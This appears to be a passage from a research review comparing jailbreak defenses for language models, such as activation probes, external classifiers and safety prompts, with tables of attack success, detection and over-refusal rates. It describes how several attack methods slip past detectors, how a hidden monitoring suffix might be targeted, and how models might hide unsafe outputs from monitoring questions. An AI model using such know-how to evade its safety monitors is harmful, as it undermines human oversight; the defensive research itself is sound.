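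Fitting a probe takes little work. Hazimeh and colleagues used only 2,048 prompts, and the same labels can be used for refitting because they describe the text. Testing probably takes more work, since a refitted probe may miss attacks that the old one caught. Minor model updates may not always require refitting, as probes fitted to LLaDA-8B also worked on a version trained for one more round.

A company whose products use five different models needs five probes and five thresholds, and it has to update each probe when it discovers a new attack. A separate classifier reads text, so the same one can protect all five models. Cunningham and colleagues compared two systems of separate classifiers, one protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the other Claude Opus 4. They considered the comparison fair because a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifier. That argument wouldn't work for a probe,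 because its input comes from the model it protects.

### The case for keeping a separate classifier

Separate classifiers could also do better than in these comparisons if they were trained differently. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their smaller classifiers on data in proportion to model size. They acknowledge that using much more data, or training a small model to imitate a large one, could make small classifiers the better choice. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) report that a much smaller moderation model at OpenAI, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best probes. They call this evidence anecdotal and give no figures.

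Internal detectors aren't always faster either. A small classifier can check the prompt in parallel with the main model, so it needn't delay the first word of the answer. The suffix probe and the retrained layer can delay it, because the main model has to process the added passage. Internal detectors do have a speed advantage when monitoring answers, because a probe can score each token as the model produces it, while a separate classifier first has to run at least one forward pass of its own.

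Perhaps the best reason to keep a separate classifier is that it makes different mistakes from a probe. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their detectors ranked a set of jailbreak attempts. The rankings of the probe and the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone, and more than averaging the scores of the two classifiers, which takes more compute. They chose the weights using the test data, but this probably had little effect, since equal weights did almost as well.

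This result supports adding a probe to a classifier more than replacing the classifier with one. A company without access to activations can still combine detectors that read text, or use other language models to monitor the conversation. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), one model writes short defensive rules in plain English after harmful responses, and the system stores them for later. After collecting rules from four families of attacks, the system refused 9.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The added refusals came from a classifier that misclassified phrases such as "kill a process" as attacks.

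### Safety prompts and probes on the same models

A safety prompt needs no labeled data, second model or access to activations. An operator can write one in minutes and use it with any model that accepts instructions, but has to weigh this convenience against any loss of protection.

Few studies test safety prompts and internal defenses side by side. Dang and colleagues tested TERM, and Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer, without comparing either to a safety prompt such as Self-Reminder. Hazimeh and colleagues did compare ReFuse with Self-Reminder and RPO, using three diffusion language models and nine sets of harmful prompts. A separate model, WildGuard, judged the responses.

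Two of the nine attacks, DIJA and PAD, work only on diffusion models. DIJA mixes blank positions into the prompt for the model to fill in, and PAD inserts tokens while the model is filling in its answer. Ordinary chat models write from left to right, so the table also gives an average without these two attacks, calculated from the published results.

| Model and defense | Attack success, all nine | Attack success, without DIJA and PAD | XSTest refusals |
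|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, no defense | 63.3% | 57.9% | 12.2% |
| LLaDA-8B, RPO | 43.5% | 32.2% | 28.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, Self-Reminder | 28.4% | 18.6% | 20.6% |
| LLaDA-8B, ReFuse | 3.3% | 2.9% | 15.6% |
| Dream-7B, no defense | 44.3% | 37.8% | 28.3% |
| Dream-7B, RPO | 17.3% | 2.5% | 58.0% |
| Dream-7B, Self-Reminder | 13.9% | 2.6% | 27.5% |
| Dream-7B, ReFuse | 13.2% | 13.3% | 33.3% |

On LLaDA-8B, the internal defense was clearly better at stopping attacks and refused fewer harmless prompts. Results were similar on the third model, LLaDA 1.5. Even the simpler of ReFuse's two probes, which reads only the prompt, cut the average attack success rate on LLaDA-8B to 11.3% without increasing XSTest refusals. Of ReFuse's detectors, this probe is the most similar to those used with ordinary chat models.

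A safety prompt can stop attacks that a probe misses. On Dream-7B, the safety prompt Self-Reminder and the probe ReFuse had nearly the same average attack success rate across all nine attacks, but Self-Reminder's was much lower without the two diffusion attacks. Most of that gap comes from ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside a harmless-looking task and succeeded 87.2% of the time against ReFuse but only 8.9% against Self-Reminder. DIJA, by contrast, succeeded 22.9% of the time against ReFuse and 89.1% against Self-Reminder.

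Hazimeh and colleagues didn't test the reminder and the probes together. Taking the lower of the two success rates for each attack on Dream-7B gives an average of about 4%. A combined defense might approach that rate if the reminder didn't disturb the probes, but it could, because adding text to the prompt changes the activations they read.

The over-refusal figures are less certain than the attack figures. Each test used about 180 prompts, so the gap between 15.6% and 20.6% on LLaDA-8B is only nine prompts. RPO raised over-refusal on Dream-7B from 28.3% to 58.0%, which is too large an increase to be chance. With either Self-Reminder or ReFuse, LLaDA-8B refused less than 1% of ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming. Dream-7B refused 2.6% of them with Self-Reminder and 1.5% with ReFuse, compared with 1.1% when undefended.

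### A prompt that only the detector uses

A prompt can also make a probe more accurate. Tillman and Mossing tested what they call prompted probing on a version of GPT-4o. They rewrote each conversation as plain text, added a question such as whether it contained violence, and asked for "Yes" or "No". A probe then read the activation at the last token, just before the model would have answered, and they used this instead of the model's reply.

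In tests on harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews, prompted probes did better than plain ones, especially with few training examples. Asking the model and comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" also worked well and required no training examples. But with enough examples, even a plain probe did better than asking. Combining the prompted probe's score and the model's reply in one detector barely improved the results.

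The method rewrites the conversation, so the model has to process the whole text again in an extra forward pass. If the question comes at the end, checks for several kinds of content can share most of that pass.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) avoids the second reading. David and Fomin work at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Their software adds a 29-token suffix to a copy of the KV cache, so the model processes only the suffix. A probe reads the activation at the suffix's last token. The software then discards the suffix's cache entries, and the model answers from the original cache, exactly as it would have without the suffix.

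They tested several suffixes of similar length on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, using 13 benchmarks of jailbreaks, other attacks and harmless requests. For each result, they trained the probe without the test dataset. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with a probe without a suffix, averaged over the nine benchmarks that contain harmful prompts. Each cell lists Llama, Qwen and Gemma in that order.

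| Content of the suffix | Change in AUROC | Change in harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 / +0.1 / +1.3 | – |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 / +0.8 / +0.6 | −9.1 / +4.7 / +17.3 |
| A request to classify it as "A" or "B" | +3.6 / +1.2 / +2.7 | −8.4 / +4.2 / +17.6 |
| A request to classify it as "malicious" or "benign" | +3.8 / +0.6 / +3.2 | +19.6 / +4.5 / +24.2 |

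Asking the model to classify the message matters more for AUROC than telling it what to look for. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin attribute the gain to the format of the request. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because asking Llama to classify messages by length lowered the AUROC by 1.6 points, while asking it to classify them by grammar raised it by 2.0.

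The last column, where the false positive rate is fixed at 1%, supports a different conclusion. The meaningless labels made the probe on Llama worse, while naming the harm raised the share of harmful prompts caught from about 31% to 51% on Llama and from 18% to 42% on Gemma. Naming the harm also beat the meaningless labels on all nine benchmarks for both models. David and Fomin recommend naming it, though they warn that measurements at a single threshold are noisy. This result matters more in practice than the AUROC because a detector in a busy service has to run at a low false positive rate. Even the best suffix, however, left about half of the harmful prompts undetected.

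### How much of the gain comes from the words

Comparing against no suffix somewhat overstates the benefit of asking for a classification, because any suffix gives the probe an extra position to read after the user's message. David and Fomin consider a neutral suffix the fairer baseline. Suffixes that asked for a classification did better than the neutral one, which asked the model to read carefully, in 38 of 52 comparisons. The median gain on Llama was 1.8 AUROC points. The average gain was larger, mainly because the neutral suffix had lowered the AUROC from 83 to 63 on one benchmark.

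The suffix's wording mattered even less for probes that combine activations from every token. Across four such designs and three models, the "malicious" or "benign" suffix raised the AUROC by an average of 1.7 points, and the fact about the ocean raised it by 1.45, calculated from the published results for one layer per model. A suffix can't change the activations of the message before it, so the gain must come entirely from the suffix's own tokens, and apparently almost any text would produce most of it.

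David and Fomin offer a partial explanation. On Gemma without a suffix, the directions in activation space that separated harmful from harmless prompts were almost perpendicular between datasets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. With a suffix that asked for a classification, the similarity was 0.90, so a probe trained on some datasets could work on others. On Llama and Qwen, a single direction already worked well across datasets without a suffix. This fits the small gain on Qwen but not the gain on Llama, which was the largest of the three in AUROC.

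Anthropic's suffix probe, by contrast, did no better than the moving-average probe, which needed no added text and used a thirtieth of the compute. This was despite a suffix that mentioned biological weapons and included a request for a classification. Training data may explain the difference, since Tillman and Mossing found that prompts helped most when examples were scarce, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had 70,000. A suffix therefore seems most useful when a developer has few examples of the attacks it wants to catch, or when its probe performs poorly without added text.

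### Does hidden text count as an extra prompt?

A 29-token suffix takes about as much computation as 29 more tokens in the user's message. On a model with 27 billion parameters, that is about 1.6 trillion operations, however long the message is. A 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 0.8 trillion operations for a message of 100 tokens and 8 trillion for one of 1,000. The suffix therefore takes more computation than the small classifier for messages shorter than about 200 tokens. David and Fomin call the overhead negligible, which is fair for long inputs but not for short questions to a large model. To check the answer too, a service would have to add the suffix again at intervals while the model writes.

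The suffix barely counts as a safety prompt, if at all, when judged by its effect on the answer. It changes neither the user's message nor the text the model answers from, so it can't make the model itself more likely to refuse. It affects the user only if the probe flags the message and the software blocks it, as with any detector. SafeProbing and Any-Depth Alignment also add text to a separate copy of the conversation, so a rule against all added text would exclude them too.

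Whether the suffix meets the standard set by Song and colleagues can be read either way. The standard requires a defense to leave the user's input unchanged, which the suffix does, and to operate within a single forward pass. David and Fomin describe their method as a single pass because the model doesn't reread the message, but the model still has to process 29 extra tokens. The method is acceptable for a host worried about altering its customers' prompts, but a plain probe is the better choice for one trying to avoid all extra computation.

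Hidden text may also give attackers a new way to interfere with the defense. The model processes the suffix after the user's message, so the message could include instructions about how to respond to any later request for a classification. David and Fomin report no test of such an attack. Tillman and Mossing raise a related concern that future models might learn to recognize a monitoring question and conceal that their own outputs are unsafe. A plain probe can't trigger this behavior because it doesn't add a question to the model's input.

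## Do these defenses work on benchmarks and attacks they were not built on?

Researchers often test a probe on new prompts from the same collections it was trained on, where it can score well just by recognizing a shared style. Users and attackers write in other ways, so developers also need to test the probe on prompts from other sources. Results on those prompts range from almost complete failure to a modest drop in performance, and the training data seems to account for much of the difference.

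### From 99.4% to 0.5%

The worst results come from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups of points. Its input was the last token's activation at the last layer. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Each dataset contributed at most 500 prompts.

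On new prompts from the same two datasets, every probe was at least 98.8% accurate. Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on AdvBench, HarmBench and a collection of harmless instructions called Dolly. The table shows the results for the two Llama models.

| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Dolly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
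| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5.4% |

No probe on any of the seven models caught more than 43.4% of either harmful set. A badly placed threshold doesn't seem to be the main problem. The probe in the last row flagged harmless Dolly prompts about ten times as often as harmful prompts, so a slightly lower threshold would probably have added more false alarms than detections.

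Wang and colleagues ran three experiments to find out what the probes had learned. In the first, they trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often words and short phrases occur in harmful and harmless prompts. Its accuracy on familiar data was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. A probe's high accuracy on familiar data therefore doesn't show whether it relies on vocabulary or detects something deeper, because either kind of classifier could score well.

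In a second, more direct experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, flagged 79.4% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench. Across three models and four harmful datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these rewrites. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless rewrites to change their sentence patterns, the Llama probe flagged only 4% of them.

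In the third experiment, the probes flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

### Harmful questions and harmless commands

The experiments are strong evidence that these probes relied on wording. It is less clear which features of the wording mattered, or whether a differently trained probe would have the same problem.

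The failure on AdvBench may be due to sentence form. ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTailsEval consist largely of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that has to separate harmful questions from harmless commands can do so partly by sentence form, and it will then tend to classify a harmful command as harmless. This is the same mistake as in the earlier two-number example, except that the harmful prompts there were commands. Wang and colleagues report no comparison of sentence forms in their datasets.

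Sentence form can't be the whole explanation, because the probes flagged only 5–21% of Dolly, which contains many questions, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood. It fits the results better to suppose that the probes reacted to questions with alarming words. Such probes would leave most of Dolly unflagged, miss the commands in AdvBench and raise false alarms on XSTest, where many prompts are questions like "How to kill a Python process". An easy test would be to rewrite the AdvBench commands as questions. If this explanation is right, the probes should catch many more of them.

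The rewriting experiment needs another explanation, because its probe was trained to tell AdvBench commands from Alpaca commands. Every AdvBench prompt in the training data was harmful, so AdvBench's usual phrasing predicted the label as well as the content did. A developer could fix this by adding the harmless rewrites to the training set, much as SingProbe's developers paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics. Wang and colleagues don't report training such a probe. Their experiment shows what a probe learns when phrasing and harm always occur together, as they do in many published training sets.

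The rewording result is also weaker than it looks, because a probe that labels every unfamiliar prompt harmless would label the reworded harmless prompts correctly. Testing the probe on reworded harmful prompts would be more useful. If it still flagged many of those, it would have to be using some of their content.

Wang and colleagues go further and call superficial learning inherent to probing, because they saw similar failures with other layers, other kinds of classifier and models without instruction tuning. But these tests used the same kind of training data, so they can't show whether the method or the data caused the failures. One test does suggest that the probes weren't using anything that safety training adds, since a probe caught 46.7% of AdvBench on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 41.7% on the chat version.

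Their last test is the best evidence against dismissing internal detection altogether. They asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, and the models answered correctly for between 96.5% and 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. So the models can tell safe prompts from unsafe ones when asked. The activation that the probe used may have contained less of this information because the model computed it without being asked. The hidden suffixes that instruct a model to classify the message are meant to bring more of this information into the activations.

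### Sixteen training datasets instead of two

If narrow training data causes the failure, a probe trained on many datasets should do better on a new one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested this with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which were similar enough to merge. About half of the prompts are harmless. The rest include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an assistant processes, such as an e-mail.

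Fomin compared two ways of testing a linear probe. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out trains the probe on 16 datasets and tests it on the 17th, repeating until each dataset has been held out. On four models, cross-validation gave AUROCs of at least 0.996. Leave-one-dataset-out gave 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.845 and 0.829 for two small Qwen models, which is 8.0 to 16.5 points lower than cross-validation.

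Some of this loss may come from how the second AUROC was calculated. It pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes, and the same score may not mean the same thing from each probe. Fomin notes that the best threshold varied widely between them. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets. On one collection of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, it fell from 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from that source to 69.1% when it had not. On another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%, so the average loss is a poor guide to the loss on a particular new dataset.

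Both studies include a probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a rough comparison of training data.

| Training data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| Fomin's other 16 datasets | 90.8% | 42.8% |

The comparison isn't exact, since Fomin used a different kind of linear classifier and a larger version of HarmBench. Still, a jump from 41.7% to 90.8% on AdvBench is hard to explain without the training data. Fomin's probe flagged only 0.4% of Dolly when Dolly was the dataset left out, so the extra detections didn't come from flagging everything. AISA's probes, also trained on a mixed collection, averaged over 90% accuracy on eight outside datasets.

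The HarmBench result is much less reassuring, and the AdvBench result depends partly on having HarmBench in the training data. When Fomin left out both datasets, the share of their prompts that the probe caught fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets lie close together in activation space, so training on one helps the probe catch prompts from the other. This suggests that broad training data helps largely because it includes prompts similar to the new ones, and less because it teaches the probe a general concept of harm.

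Leaving both of the main jailbreak datasets out of the probe's training data lowered detection only slightly, from 70.8% to 69.8%. This does not show that the probe generalizes to a type of attack it has never seen, because three of the mixed datasets still in the training data also contain jailbreaks or similar attempts to manipulate a model.

Detection also depends on which token the probe reads. Fomin's main probe used the last token of the user's message. Moving it to the last template token, just before the answer, raised detection from 42.8% to 65.0% on HarmBench and from 90.8% to 97.7% on AdvBench. This fits the earlier finding that the refusal signal is strongest at that token, since chat models refuse many plain requests like the ones in these datasets. But on a set of injections hidden in e-mails, the same change cut detection from 71.4% to 29.1%. No combination of layer and position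 was best for every dataset.

The false positive rate also varied between datasets. At the default threshold, the probe flagged 6.8% of the prompts in the harmless datasets. It flagged 2% of OpenOrca, a set of ordinary instructions, but 17.4% of a collection of business e-mails. Even a 2% rate would produce an unmanageable number of false alarms on a busy service.

### Why the gap is hard to remove

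Fomin's explanation is that the activations make it easy to tell which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from raw activations was right 89.1% of the time. Since 11 of the 17 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, knowing the dataset usually reveals the label. A probe can therefore do very well in cross-validation by learning, for example, that business e-mails are harmless, which doesn't help it classify prompts from a dataset it was not trained on.

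To keep the probe from relying on information that identifies the dataset, Fomin deleted from the activations the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets, trained the probe on what remained and repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 percentage points, whereas deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Detection rose by 21.4 points on the injections hidden in e-mails but fell by 34.4 points on a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools. The directions that identify datasets apparently also carry some of the signal that the probe needs.

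Six other standard remedies did little better. They included giving small datasets more weight and training against a second classifier that predicts the dataset. The best of the seven raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

Fomin also looked for the individual features responsible for the gap, using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature is meant to stand for one concept. For each of the 50 features with the largest weights in the probe, Fomin compared the weight before and after leaving out each dataset. On Llama, 14 of the 50 (28%) lost more than half their weight or changed sign when one particular dataset was left out. The cutoff of half is arbitrary, and other cutoffs give shares from 14% to 56%. Deleting the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same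 information, so Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

Detectors that read text also transfer poorly, so replacing a probe with a text classifier doesn't solve the problem. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the plain harmful requests in Fomin's collection but only 28.9% of the jailbreaks. At a similar false positive rate, the probe caught 64.7% of the plain requests and 59.5% of the jailbreaks. Two smaller classifiers built to find prompt injections did worse. One missed 92% of the injections hidden in other material and every plain harmful request, though it arguably wasn't built to detect the latter. The other caught nearly everything but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

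### Perfect detection at the first layer

Success is much easier on known attack types. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports probes that predicted with over 80% accuracy whether a jailbreak would succeed on three models, but limits the claim to attack types in the training data. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher detection rates, many of them exactly 100%.

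Mia and colleagues' defense uses a support vector machine with a curved boundary to classify the last token's activation at one layer, and refuses any prompt the classifier flags. They trained the classifier on 52,000 harmless prompts, 32,490 direct malicious prompts and 9,830 jailbreaks from nine attack methods. They tested the defense on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, using HarmBench requests both in plain form and disguised by the same nine methods.

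At layer 0, the first layer of the model, the classifier detected 100% of the prompts from eight of the nine methods and 86–88% of those from the ninth, a collection of techniques called Jailbroken. But it caught only 50–53% of the plain HarmBench requests at the same layer, even though a detector of harmful intent should find a plain request at least as easily as a disguised one.

The likely reason is that the classifier recognized the disguises. At the first layer, attention has run only once, directly on the vectors for individual tokens, so the last token's activation can reflect which words appear in the prompt but little of what they mean together. That is enough to recognize a long role-play template or a block of code that appears in hundreds of training examples, but not to tell that a short request is dangerous. Wang and colleagues found something similar with ordinary prompts.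 Their first-layer probes were 94–98% accurate on familiar data but caught at most 32.5% of AdvBench.

Mia and colleagues describe the result as robustness to unseen jailbreak prompts. The underlying requests were new, but GUARD-SLM had already learned from examples of all nine attack methods, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a new method. This training also gives it an advantage over the other defenses in their comparison. For example, GUARD-SLM let through no attacks by CodeChameleon, which hides requests in encrypted code, while Self-Reminder let through 25.5%. But GUARD-SLM had 520 examples of that attack to learn from, and Self-Reminder had none.

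By layer 16, the classifier on Llama-2-7B caught 99.5% of the plain HarmBench requests, although HarmBench wasn't among its training sources. On Vicuna-7B it caught at most 93.5%. The classifier did far better on HarmBench than the probes trained by Wang and colleagues, which again suggests that more and broader training data helps. But the layer-by-layer tables give only detection rates, not the matching false positive rates, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from flagging more prompts of every kind.

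The first-layer result also affects how to interpret Kadali and Papalexakis's finding that jailbreaks and harmless prompts become separable early in the model. They suggest that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after it reads the input, but recognizable templates would produce the same pattern. Their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because their test and training jailbreaks come from the same source.

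Recognizing templates is still useful because many attackers copy published prompts, but it shouldn't count as evidence that a defense will stop new prompts.

### How the Gemini probes handled new kinds of input

Some probes transfer better. McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic conversations and report good results on real ones. This is evidence that probes can learn more than the style of their training data. However, these probes looked for high-stakes conversations in general, and the people in those conversations weren't trying to hide anything.

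Kramár and colleagues set a harder test for their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which resemble ordinary questions from programmers and security staff. The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no very long prompts or jailbreaks. The test sets included all four, and even the short prompts and multi-turn conversations differed from those used in training. For example, the ordinary harmless test prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding.

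The table compares a linear probe that uses the mean score, the windowed attention probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the prompt. Each probe is the one from 100 training runs that performed best on a separate validation set.

| Test prompts | Similar prompts in training? | Mean linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
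| Harmless coding prompts, flagged | Yes | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts, flagged | No | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks, missed | Yes | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks over several turns, missed | Yes | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Long attacks, missed | No | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | No | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automated red-teaming, missed | No | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
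| Weighted error over all test sets | | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The two probes were trained on the same prompts, but one missed nearly all the long attacks and the other missed 3%. A probe can therefore do poorly on new data because of how it combines its scores as well as because of its training data. The selected probe also missed far fewer of the known jailbreaks than the other, and did better on them than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it wasn't trained on any of them.

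These two successes probably have the same cause. Kramár and colleagues made the long attacks by inserting a harmful request into a prompt filled with computer code, and the jailbreaks by applying published techniques, such as adding a suffix, to harmful requests. Many of these prompts still contain the original request word for word. A probe applied to short windows can detect that request, while averaging over the whole prompt dilutes it.

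For the automated red-teaming prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as a natural part of a story, and another model checked that the answer was harmful. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these prompts, hardly fewer than the mean linear probe did and about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Focusing on the right part of the prompt no longer helps much when the request itself is reworded. Latent Guard had a similar weakness, catching nearly all suffix attacks but far fewer persuasion attacks. Kramár and colleagues call the red-teaming dataset adaptive, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each story in one attempt and didn't revise it to get past the probe, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

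The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included attacks of this kind.

Kramár and colleagues overstate their results somewhat when they write that one of their probes "outperforms all LLMs". Their table shows a weighted error of 2.50% for that probe, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only Flash Lite did worse, at 3.71%. The uncertainty is large enough that the best detectors could rank differently in another test. It would be fairer to say that the probes came close to the larger models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

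The weighted error also depends heavily on the chosen weights. Because they penalize false alarms on ordinary prompts most, a detector can miss four in ten of the rewritten attacks and still have a total error below 3%. Weights suited to an operator mainly worried about skilled attackers would give a higher error for the same results. Another version of the selected design, the one with an error of 2.50%, missed only 22.97% of the red-teaming prompts, but it flagged slightly more of the long harmless prompts (1.85%) and its results varied more between training runs.

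### Attacks that change from month to month

A detector that works on today's attacks can lose accuracy as users share new ones. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. The detector was an external classifier, a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model that reads only the prompt, so the results apply to probes only by analogy.

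The detector was trained on the first month and left unchanged. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Over the whole period, it caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but that average includes the early months, when it missed fewer.

Retraining the detector every week raised this to 99.7% without new human labels. Each week the detector labeled the new prompts itself, and Piet and colleagues added them to its training data with those labels. Using the correct labels instead gave the same result. The method works when attacks change gradually, because the detector still flags a new template that borrows phrases from an old one, then learns the template's new phrases in the next round of training.

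The data may make this look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks for each day, favoring templates with many votes or a fast-growing number of them, and added a different harmful request to each. Much of the change over time is therefore in which templates are popular. They also excluded attacks written by software and assumed that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who did know could exploit the retraining, because any attack the detector labels harmless is used as a harmless training example in the next round.

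A probe should be easier to retrain weekly than a 3-billion-parameter classifier. Fomin could train each linear probe in minutes once the activations were available. But an operator would need to store activations from recent traffic or run those prompts through the model again.

Piet and colleagues built a second system to find attacks too unfamiliar for the retrained detector by testing what a prompt does. If an answer looks harmful, a language model separates the user's request from the text around it. The system puts ten other harmful requests into that text, each for a different kind of harm, and gives the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the surrounding text as a jailbreak. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it was better at finding attacks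 unlike those in the training data, such as GCG suffixes. Because its false positive rate is higher, they suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could label them for the next round of training.

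## Does a defense that works on one model work on another?

When a company replaces its model, the activations that its defense reads also change. Papers often report that a defense "generalizes across models", but they use the phrase for three different claims. The first is that the method works on a new model after someone collects that model's activations and fits a new probe or direction. The second is that the same relative layer, threshold and sign (whether a high score means harmful or harmless) work on a new model without tuning. The third is that a detector fitted on one model works on another with its learned weights unchanged.

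A company that reused settings from another model would skip the tuning but still have to fit the probe to its own model. With direct transfer, it could download a finished probe.

Most studies test only refitting the defense to each model, and even that doesn't always work. AISA's probes averaged over 90% accuracy on models as different as Llama-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, but TERM hardly reduced the success of attacks on Qwen3-8B. Naming the harm in a hidden suffix helped a probe on Gemma far more than one on Qwen. Other studies test only one model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, fits probes to the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and reports an F1 of 99% on one collection and 83% and 84% on two others.

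### A trend in the model's uncertainty

A signal that needs no training should be easier to use on a new model. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in how a model's uncertainty about the next token changes over a prompt.

They measured this uncertainty partway through the model with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer instead of the last one. This gives a rough set of next-token probabilities at that point. They took the entropy of these probabilities, as TERM does with attention weights, but without scaling it to a maximum of 1:

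H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and a higher value means more uncertainty.

Each position in the prompt has its own entropy, and Kendall's τ measures whether these values tend to rise or fall. It compares every pair of positions:

τ = (pairs in which the later value is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / all pairs

For the entropies 5, 3, 4 and 2, the later value is higher in one pair and lower in five, so τ is (1 − 5) / 6 = −0.67. A second measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts on that model. If that direction is down, the example's monotonicity is 2/3, because two of its three steps go down.

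Nikolenko and colleagues compared three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) with two sets of harmless prompts, from UltraChat and WildJailbreak. The table gives the average AUROC over the six combinations, at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

| Model | Layer | Trend on harmful prompts | Kendall's τ, AUROC | Monotonicity, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 32 | Down | 0.798 | 0.941 |
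| Qwen3-8B | 25 of 36 | Down | 0.752 | 0.941 |
| Gemma-7B | 19 of 28 | Up | 0.796 | 0.759 |

The trend in uncertainty was more consistent across models than its level. On UltraChat and AdvBench, Kendall's τ, which measures the trend, had an AUROC between 0.793 and 0.826 on all three models, while the AUROC of average entropy ranged from 0.617 on Gemma to 0.889 on Qwen3. However, the averages in the table include some weak results. On Qwen3, τ had an AUROC of only 0.541 at separating UltraChat from StrongREJECT.

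### What happens if nobody changes the sign

Nikolenko and colleagues write that they applied no model-specific tuning, but they used held-out data to choose the sign separately for each model. A falling trend suggests harm in Llama, while a rising trend does in Gemma. If an operator ran the Llama detector unchanged on Gemma, it would reverse every comparison between a harmful and a harmless prompt. The AUROC would fall from 0.796 to 1 − 0.796 = 0.204, meaning the detector would rank the harmless prompt as more dangerous about 80% of the time.

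The sign is easy to correct, since twenty labeled prompts of each kind would almost always be enough to reveal it. However, the operator has to check it for every model, and perhaps again after every update, because Nikolenko and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning could reverse the direction.

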